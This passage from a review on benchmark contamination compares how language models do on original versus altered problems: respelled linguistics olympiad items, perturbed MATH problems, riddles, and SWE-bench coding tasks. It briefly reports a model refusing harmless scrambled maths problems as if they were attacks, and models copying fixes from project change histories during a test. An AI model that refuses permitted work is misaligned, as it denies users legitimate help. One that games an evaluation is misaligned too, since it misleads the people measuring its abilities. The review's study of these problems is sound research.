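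Averaging over many problems helps, as does tracking how probabilities change during training. Yan and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B while training it with rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench both stayed high, and Llama and OLMo showed no such split. The researchers then traced the effect to certain layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting units there. This is good evidence that something in those layers affects the answers, but to find it they assumed that every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked. Some of those questions may have improved for other reasons, such as better answer formatting.

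### What access each test needs

| Test | What the evaluator needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Completing a partial problem | Written output, and preferably control over the exact text the model receives |
| Immediate answers, marked right or wrong | Written output |
| Immediate answers, scored by probability | The probability of each token in the correct answer |
| Perplexity of a problem | The probability of each token in a text the evaluator supplies |
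| Random-reward training, or tracing an effect to certain layers | The model's weights |

Companies that offer a model only through a website or programming interface often withhold its probabilities and nearly always withhold its weights. Even tests that need only written output work less well on these models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem in its official chat format, compared with 53.6% without that format. Users of a commercial chat model usually cannot remove the chat format. They can ask for an immediate answer, but they often cannot tell whether the model did hidden reasoning first.

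## Linguistics and mathematics competition problems in altered form

An evaluator who can see only a model's written answers can still test for recall by altering the problem. The model receives the altered version as an ordinary chat question, with no limit on how long it can reason. If it solves the original but not the altered version, it may have relied on recall to solve the original.

An evaluator can disguise a problem by changing its surface but keeping the reasoning it requires. A model that worked out the original should also solve the disguised version, while a model that recognised the original may fail. An evaluator can also change the problem itself so that the remembered answer or method is wrong. A model that relies on memory should then give the old answer or repeat the old steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies both ideas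 to school mathematics problems that models had answered without any written reasoning.

Two early examples, both from 2024, are GSM1K, a set of new school problems modelled on the older GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic, which changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Rewording is the mildest way to alter a problem. It removed the drop after the cutoff on the programming problems described earlier, but a model can still answer a reworded problem with a memorized number.

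### Respelling a language

Linguistics olympiads are contests for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in a language the students are unlikely to know, with English translations. The students work out the rules and use them to translate something new. The problem sheet contains everything they need. But a model may have learned the language in training, and past problems are online with their solutions.

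In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and respelled the foreign language in each one, swapping its letters according to a fixed list but keeping its grammar and meanings the same. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed details about where people speak it. The test has 6,995 questions, including the originals and up to six respellings of each problem.

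Swapping letters at random could make a problem unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The two vowels in each pair have similar lip and tongue positions. A respelling may therefore exchange one pair for another, but it must keep the vowels of each pair together.

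This small example respells real Turkish words using invented letter substitutions. Among the vowels, *e* becomes *o*, *o* becomes *ö* and *ö* becomes *e*. Their partners change to match, so *i* becomes *u*, *u* becomes *ü* and *ü* becomes *i*. Among the consonants, *s* becomes *t*, *t* becomes *v*, *v* becomes *z* and *z* becomes *s*.

| English | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house; without a house | ev; evsiz | oz; oztus |
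| salt; without salt | tuz; tuzsuz | vüs; vüstüs |
| milk; without milk | süt; sütsüz | tiv; tivtis |
| meat; without meat | et; ? | ov; ? |

In the respelled version, the ending is always *t*, a vowel and *s*. The vowel is *u* after *o*, *ü* after *ü*, and *i* after *i*. The word *ov* has the same vowel as *oz*, so the answer is *ovtus*. The same steps lead to *etsiz* in the original. But a model that knows Turkish can write *etsiz* without looking at the examples, while knowing Turkish does not help it find *ovtus*.

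Khouja and colleagues wrote separate rules for each problem, because each depends on different features of its language. They also kept clues that contestants were likely to use. In a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many students got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* means "box". Respelling that word would have made the problem much harder, so they left it unchanged. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad then checked a sample of the respelled problems and found that the same reasoning still solved them.

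### Scores on original and respelled problems

The researchers tested fifteen models and counted an answer only if it matched the official one exactly. The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. On the respelled problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% when it reasoned first and 30% when it did not, and o3-mini scored 31% at high effort and 13% at low effort. GPT-5 solved 81% of the easiest respelled problems but only 31% of the hardest.

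Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by a model's worst result across its respellings. GPT-5's score fell to 29%, which they see as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But some of this fall is inevitable, because a model that solves a question half the time, whatever the spelling, will nearly always fail at least one of six attempts.

### Removing the clues

The most direct evidence about recall comes from a control in which the researchers deleted the example translations and other key information. Without that information, nobody can solve the problems by reasoning, so any correct answer must come from a guess, knowledge of the language or memory of the problem.

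When the team first ran this control, OpenAI's o1-preview still got about 7% of the answers right in the original spelling, but under 1% in the respelled versions. In a later run, GPT-4o scored 8% on the originals and 2% on the respelled problems, and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 5% and 3%. Many of the correct answers on the respelled problems were probably guesses, since some answers are single digits or a choice between yes and no. Without the answers that are easy to guess, GPT-4o scored 7% on the originals and 1% on the respelled problems. In one case, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any of the examples.

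This control comes close to measuring *r*, the chance that a model without the necessary reasoning ability answers correctly. If *r* is 7%, one correct answer raises the probability that the model has that ability from the earlier 30% to 86%. If *r* is 1%, the probability rises to 98%. But 7% is probably too low for the original problems in normal use, because a model with partial knowledge of a language can use the examples to recall more of it. The 7% is also an average over many languages, so *r* may be far higher for a Welsh problem and close to zero for a language with a few thousand speakers.

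Deleting all the clues at once shows only whether a model can answer without any of them. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes single examples from similar puzzles and records which questions depend on each one. An evaluator can then check whether a model still correctly answers the questions that depend on a removed example.

### Knowing the language without having seen the problem

A model can do better on the original spelling without having seen the problem, because it knows some of the language. To separate this effect from prior exposure to the problem, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five problems from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online.

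| Model | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse on the respelled versions, although none could have memorized the answers. Five problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the researchers' view that the drop comes largely from the models' knowledge of the languages. The fall from 59% to 48% on the full set therefore shows how much the original spelling helped, rather than measuring contamination, and having seen the olympiad problems may account for only a small part of it.

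Drops were also larger for widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and by 57 on an Italian one. At the two highest levels of difficulty, the drop grew with the number of speakers. If respelling only made text awkward to read, it should lower scores about as much for rare languages as for common ones. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a model that scores 10% on a problem in a rare language can drop by at most 10 points.

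### Whether respelled problems are harder to read

Strange spelling might make a problem harder even for someone who doesn't know the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 people who spoke only English. They gave each person one of six fairly easy problems, half of them in the original spelling and half respelled. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. Because the participants didn't know the languages, the difference of about 6 points is a rough estimate of how much unfamiliar spelling alone lowers scores.

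The estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval that runs from a loss of about 12 points to no loss. Random guessing would have scored 9%, and only half the participants beat that. Participants also tended to spend less time on the respelled problems, perhaps because these looked harder, so some of the loss may have come from giving up early.

The comparison with models on the same six problems is also unclear. Khouja and colleagues give two figures for the models' average drop, 8.6 points and 12.8 points, probably from different sets of models. Both are larger than the human drop but close to or inside its range of uncertainty. As a share of the original score, people lost about 26%, while the models lost 19% by the first figure and 46% by the second. Reasoning models lost about as many points as people did. The trial therefore suggests that respelling lowers many models' scores more than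 people's, but it doesn't establish whether the strongest models lose more than people do.

Respelling causes a problem for models that people do not have, because models process text in tokens. The usual way of dividing words into tokens suits common letter sequences, which respelling breaks up. To see whether this explained the drop, the researchers tested the multilingual model Aya 23 with the foreign words divided in different ways.

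| How the foreign words reached the model | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| With a dash between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone do not explain the drop, since dividing the words differently never helped. That is true of the respelled problems, but dashes also shrank the gap between the two spellings from 3.7 points to 0.6, mostly by making the originals harder. One would expect this if familiar letter sequences gave the original spelling much of its advantage. Those sequences may help because they are easy to process or because they let the model recognise Turkish or Finnish, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. All the scores are also very low, and the model is much weaker than the leading ones.

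*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much reading difficulty can matter. The researchers disguised AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text back and forth across a grid, and told the model how to undo the change whenever this was not obvious. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, but two smaller open models lost about half of theirs. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

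Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the loss for a failure of reasoning.

The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are weaker evidence against recall than they may seem. A model that follows the instructions recovers the original text of a published problem and can then recall the answer as easily as before. The problems in respelled languages avoid this weakness because the model gets no key for turning the text back into Turkish.

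### Small edits to mathematics problems

An evaluator has to change a problem, not just disguise it, to catch a model that remembers a method and uses it where it no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little of the wording as possible and making sure that both new answers differed from the original one. The original method had to work on the simple version and fail on the hard one.

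In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the solver must find the probability that three of them chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. A simple change might be to seat twelve people instead, in which case the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55.

In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The original problem only required the three to sit in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must also sit in the middle. This is true of a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three people must sit consecutively, but then gave the original problem's answer of 1/12.

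Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, without letting them run programs. These are some of the results.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

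o1-mini did as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so it was evidently not just reciting answers. On the hard versions it did 16.5 points worse than on the simple ones. Every other model also did worse on the hard versions than on the originals.

### Errors that reuse the old method

Many of the hard versions really are harder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so a drop in scores on them does not show that a model was relying on memory. The students often raised the degree of a polynomial, or made a number so large that trying every case became impractical. The researchers did not give either version to human solvers, so there is no independent measure of how much harder the problems became.

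Instead, they looked at the hard problems that each model had failed after solving the original or the simple version. After inspecting 20 of these errors from each of two models, they estimated that memorization caused 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed an error to memorization if, for example, the model assumed that the original conditions still held or applied the original technique without checking whether it still fitted.

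With only 20 errors sampled, the true share of errors that came from reusing the old approach could be from about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and from 9% to 49% for Claude. The models made errors of the kind sampled on 20% to 47% of the problems. If o1-mini was at the bottom of that range, reusing the old approach lowered its score by about 8 percentage points (40% of 20), and other mistakes, such as algebra slips and missed cases, accounted for the rest.

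Deciding whether an error comes from memory also takes judgment. One original problem asks for all whole numbers *n* that satisfy

⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is 5. The hard version changes the equation to

⌊*n*²/9⌋ − ⌊*n*/3⌋² = 2

and asks for only the smallest solution, which is 10. o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both as its answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory of the original question, which did ask for all the solutions. That is plausible, but the model had solved the new equation correctly, and a person who had never seen the original might also overlook the word "smallest". In 20 more attempts it made this mistake five times and answered correctly every other time.

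Outright recitation was rare. For 15 of the 18 models, less than 10% of wrong answers on the hard versions of altered problems were the correct answers to the originals. The researchers found only one case in which a model repeated its response to the original problem word for word.

They also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered question, which roughly indicates the effect of remembering the original perfectly. Nearly all the models improved on the simple versions. On the hard ones, most improved by less than 5 points, because the old solution helped with some problems and misled the models on others. For example, a model might copy a step that no longer applied. Some of these gains and losses would have happened anyway, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

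### Separating memory from difficulty

Some of the study's results test recall better, although Huang and colleagues give them less emphasis. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from the part of MATH that developers may use for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. The students edited both parts in the same way, so scores should fall on both if the simple changes made problems harder, but mainly on the training problems if the models remembered them.

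| Model | Training part: original | Training part: simple change | Test part: original | Test part: simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath, a small mathematics model, lost 25 points on the training part and nothing on the test part. Greater difficulty cannot explain that difference, and the drop is much too large to be chance. Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern more weakly. GPT-4o's difference could easily be noise, and Claude's score fell slightly more on the test part. These results give little evidence that the stronger models depended on the exact training problems. But the test part of MATH is also public, so a model may have memorized both parts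 equally well, which this comparison would not detect.

Later work has made results on the hard versions more difficult to interpret. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote mathematics problems to make them harder, and the models it tested lost an average of 21.7% of their original scores. Even GPT-5 did worse. In MATH-Perturb, o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%, a loss of 17% of its original score. Added difficulty could cause a drop of that size even without memorization.

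*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reused the 115 test problems to check whether models repeat their old approach. It classified the steps in each solution by strategy and compared the mix of strategies across versions. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones. Its mix of strategies diverged more from its mix on the originals in the hard versions (0.066) than in the simple ones (0.043). The other five models showed the same pattern. This suggests that the models adapted to the hard problems to some degree, although they may still have reused the old method on particular ones.

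*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compared four open models on whether they could still solve competition problems after the problems were altered. Whenever two models had a result for the same problem, the results agreed (20 of 20 pairs). This suggests that whether a model still succeeds depends on the problem rather than on what that particular model memorized. However, the sample is small, and the models may all have trained on many of the same web pages, so they could agree because they memorized the same material.

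A cleaner approach is to change a problem in a way that cannot affect its difficulty. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote a very easy problem for this purpose in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is also his sister. Only the numbers change between versions, and none is above 7.

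GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time in 60 attempts and another almost never. The researchers then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, to check that models could read the text and do the addition. Models answered these reliably with every set of numbers. So neither difficulty nor trouble reading the text can explain why GPT-4's success depended on the numbers. Whatever steps it followed did not carry over to problems of the same kind, so they were not reasoning as defined here. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek's R1 did better on these problems, but their scores also varied strongly with the numbers.

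### Riddles without the trick

An evaluator can also make the altered problem easier than the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick explanation.

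The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in spring 2026. They also tested 100 adults on both versions, with six riddles each, and left out the few answers from people who already knew the riddle.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

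People found the altered riddles clearly easier than the originals, yet every model did worse on them. In 90.8% of their errors on these riddles, the models gave an inventive explanation where a literal one was enough. The human results are the best answer so far to the objection that altered problems are simply harder.

The study also links the errors to memory. As with the MATH-500 problems, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The model with the best recall reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that could complete a riddle well was more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve its altered version (0.76). If the altered riddles were just confusing, it isn't obvious why models would do worse on those whose originals they remembered.

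A more charitable explanation for some of the errors is that a model that recognises a famous riddle may treat the changed word as the user's misquotation and answer the original question. The altered riddle also still ends with the question of how this is possible, which suggests a trick. Most people who read the same words were not misled, but few of them would have recognised the riddle. Under either explanation the model is answering a remembered question, but only the less charitable one implies that it could not have answered the question as written.

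*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found something similar with famous probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching when the researchers changed the problem so that staying was the right choice. The researchers also disguised other classic puzzles without changing the probabilities, and scores fell by more than 20% on average. Judging by the human trial with respelled languages, less familiar wording may explain some of that drop.

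The models that answered without extended reasoning did worst on the disguised probability puzzles. None of the nine models in the riddle study used extended reasoning either, so their 50.7% result may poorly predict how they would do with it. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of the riddles correctly and usually detected when the trick had been removed.

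## SWE-bench Verified: software bugs whose fixes were already public

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from twelve open-source Python projects, all of which programmers had already fixed in public. A riddle or an olympiad problem fits on a page, but to fix one of these bugs a model has to find the faulty lines among hundreds of files and change them without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and for about 18 months AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they announced new models.

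### From a bug report to a test problem

People who find a bug in a project on GitHub describe it in a public report called an issue. Someone then writes a fix, often with tests, and the project's maintainers accept it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, paired 2,294 issues with the code changes that resolved them. Some of the issues were vague and some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

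The model receives the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It can search the files, edit them and run code, but it doesn't see the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. A program then runs those tests on the model's version. Some check that the bug is gone and fail on the old code, while others check that code that already worked still does. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

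Most of the fixes are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewing engineers thought 39% would take an experienced colleague less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest from about 2013. The collection was complete by October 2023, so any model with a training cutoff in 2024 or later could have trained on all 500 fixes.

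It could have done so even if its developer had deleted every copy of the test. A fix becomes part of the program, so a model trained on a recent copy of Django has also been trained on the corrected code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of bug-fixing problems and found that more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' later code. A model trained only on that code has seen the corrected lines but not the bug reports that prompted them. It could have learned which report belongs to which fix from the public discussions on GitHub.

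### What the models could reproduce

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. For every problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the fix. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each one. One model judged how much each reply revealed. Because GPT-5 had the gold patch (the reference fix), its questions might have given the answer away, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not leaked too much.

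The clearest example is a bug in how Django checked usernames. Django compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow names made up entirely of letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so Django accepted names that ended with a line break. The gold patch replaced the dollar sign in two places in one file with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

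GPT-5 prompted Gemini with only the problem's label, django-11099, and requested the task and the fix word for word. Gemini gave the correct file, both old lines, both new lines and their line numbers, though it got the issue's title slightly wrong. The label doesn't contain enough information to work out the fix, so Gemini had almost certainly been trained on the fix.

OpenAI's other two examples are weaker. In one, GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title, which mentioned a database query "when username is None" (no username was given). It correctly recalled that the new code stops if either the username or the password is missing, but it put this check too early. The gold patch first looks for a username supplied under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version stops before doing so, so a login that used an email address this way would always fail. OpenAI nevertheless describes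 the answer as the exact gold patch.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy package Astropy. The gold patch deleted these lines, so they were in the files given to a model working on the problem. The question also told Opus what the change was meant to prevent. Opus had evidently memorized part of Astropy, but this example is weak evidence that it had memorized the fix.

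OpenAI published one example for each model and no totals. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide a rough count from a similar experiment. They showed a model the label and a few details of an issue, added more details round by round, and had people compare the model's answers with the hidden fix. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the problems, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests. The lower figure is more reliable evidence of recall, because the higher one includes problems where the model only named the right file or function, which is often easy to guess from the issue.

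### Naming the file from the bug report

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) had already tested how well models could do this. They gave ten models the project's name and the issue's text, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best. The table's last column leaves out issues that mentioned a file path or an import, which would have revealed the answer.

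| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues without a path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other problems from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same twelve projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The seven other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are so widely used that models have surely trained on their code. Liang and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the models' particular familiarity with the SWE-bench projects and problems.

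But the file containing a bug is easier to guess in some projects than in others. Anyone who knows Django would look for a bug in the username check in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, even without remembering a past fix there. The researchers don't show that the seven other projects are as predictable. The drop from 76% to 59% within the same twelve projects is better evidence, and it is too large to be chance. OpenAI had selected the Verified issues partly for their clarity, though, and nobody had done that for the newer ones, which may explain some of the drop.

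*RepoMirage* (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified problems it solved. The model may have remembered these fixes, or it may have needed little searching because the bug reports were clear and the projects familiar.

Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before each changed passage and asked them to continue, much like the partial-problem test on MATH-500. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. They did not compare these results with newer problems, though, and some of the passages are probably short enough to guess.

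A test in which models rewrote whole missing functions compared Verified with newer issues from the same projects. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Opus 4's functions also appeared in the human version, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. Much of this overlap could come from remembering the code as it was before the fix, since a small fix leaves most of a function unchanged.

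### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI also checked whether the tests were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, but 82 problems are still 16.4% of the 500. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the 500 were faulty.

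The tests for 49 of the problems were too narrow, requiring details of the human fix that a correct solution didn't need. One issue is a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

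In another 26 problems, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one change to the algebra package SymPy resolved three issues. The model is given only one of them, but the tests check all three.

A model that remembers the gold patch can pass these tests anyway. One Django problem requires a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that this option was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the option in version 4.1. This was one of 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

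Passing a problem like this can be better evidence of recall than of skill. Suppose one in ten correct, independent solutions to the pylint problem uses the name `get_annotation`, and a model that remembers the fix always uses it. If recall and skill were equally likely explanations beforehand, a pass raises the probability of recall to 91%. The real figure may be lower, because the same file already has a function called `get_visibility`, and a model that follows the project's naming conventions might well choose the right name.

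Flawed tests matter most near the top of the scale. If two equally skilled models can't pass any of the 82 flawed problems through their own work but solve all 418 others, both score 83.6%. If one of them has also memorized the required detail for half of the flawed problems, it scores 91.8% without being any better at fixing bugs.

Real scores have passed that point. *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2026, gives 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. To reach its score, Mythos Preview must have passed the tests for at least about 50 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have recalled some of those fixes or been good at guessing what the maintainers would do. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some problems nearly impossible.

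### The replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had published in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. To avoid narrow tests, the researchers told the model what the tests required, including any new function names that mattered.

The researchers tried to prevent contamination in two ways. They took 276 problems from the private code of start-ups, which web crawlers can't reach. They took the 731 public problems from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute a modified version to share it on the same terms, and they expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This second protection is weak because the code is still on the public web. When OpenAI questioned models about the public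 problems, it found some contamination, but it was rarer than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole gold patch.

GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%, respectively. Recall could have contributed to these gaps, but the private problems may also be harder, and the researchers had no human results to compare the two sets.

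OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point is debatable, because Deng and colleagues' own paper gives 43.6% for the best model of September 2025. Scores depend partly on the software that connects a model to the files and on how many steps the model may take. Progress was fast either way. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview.

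OpenAI then audited this set too. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 problems broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit, reports that 15% to 24% of the problems are unsolvable and that some tests still required exact class names that a model would have to guess or remember.

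The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 problems, but the engineers judged only 482 in the benchmark to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken problems have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 problems. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 problems with other faults, such as strict tests or missing instructions. Recall is one possible explanation, though OpenAI checked for faulty problems in its second audit, not for memorized fixes.

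Some models could get the fixes without remembering them from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying fixes from the projects' change histories during the test.

### How much did recall raise the scores?

There is strong evidence that models had seen many of the Verified fixes, but it is much harder to tell how many problems they solved because of that. A model that reads the username report and knows Python's rules can replace the dollar sign without having seen the fix, so Gemini's ability to recite that fix may have added nothing to its score.

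Wu and colleagues tried to estimate the effect by removing problems whose fixes were probably in the training data. They first checked whether a model had trained on a project by asking it to complete unusual snippets of the project's code. If so, they counted a problem as contaminated when the fixed code was still present in the project's last version before the model's cutoff.

The best entry on the public leaderboard, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model, solved 78.8% of all 500 problems but 74.7% of the 174 that remained. The other nine leading entries' scores fell somewhat more, by up to 11.8% of their original values. GPT-4, from 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%.

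Part of this drop occurs because the remaining problems are harder. Problems rated at one to four hours of work made up 8% of the full set but 14% of the remaining problems. Giving each difficulty level its original weight raises Doubao-Seed's score on the remaining problems to 77.6%, only about one point below its score on the full set. GPT-4's score rises to 15.0%, which is still a large loss. Wu and colleagues report that the leading entries lost more than 20% of their scores on the one-to-four-hour problems, but only 25 of those problems remained, so a few could account for the loss.

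These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Fixes that later disappeared from a project may have been in unusually complicated code, which would make those problems harder than others at the same difficulty level. But an older copy of the project, or a discussion of the fix, could have been in the training data, in which case the supposedly clean scores include some recall too.

Having a fix in the training data did not guarantee that a model would solve the problem. All ten leading entries failed 30 problems whose fixes had probably been in their training data, and in 16 of these the main difficulty was finding the right place in the code to change. In one of the 16, the fix was a single line in Django's time-zone code, but a model edited a different function in another file. All ten entries also solved 61 problems whose fixes had probably not been in the data.

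Chen and colleagues altered the projects instead of removing problems. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote passages near the bug, while checking that the bug remained. After these changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall.

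Most of the loss came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2.0. New names make it harder to use a memorized fix, but they also make it harder to use the ordinary knowledge of Django that a professional would be expected to have. On one Django problem, a model took 217 steps after the changes, up from 37, and submitted the same fix.

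To check whether the changes themselves made problems harder, the researchers applied them to 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes do not make problems much harder, but the check is weak. A drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five problems, which chance could hide. The model may also have known the newer projects less well than Django, so changing their names may have affected it less. To separate memory of the fixes from knowledge of the projects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the fixes in their training data.

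## Adding test problems to training on purpose

To measure how much seeing a solution in training raises a model's score, researchers train two models on the same data but add test problems to only one model's data. Tests from the outside cannot measure this effect. Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, so researchers have mostly run this experiment with small models.

### What a leaked problem adds to the score

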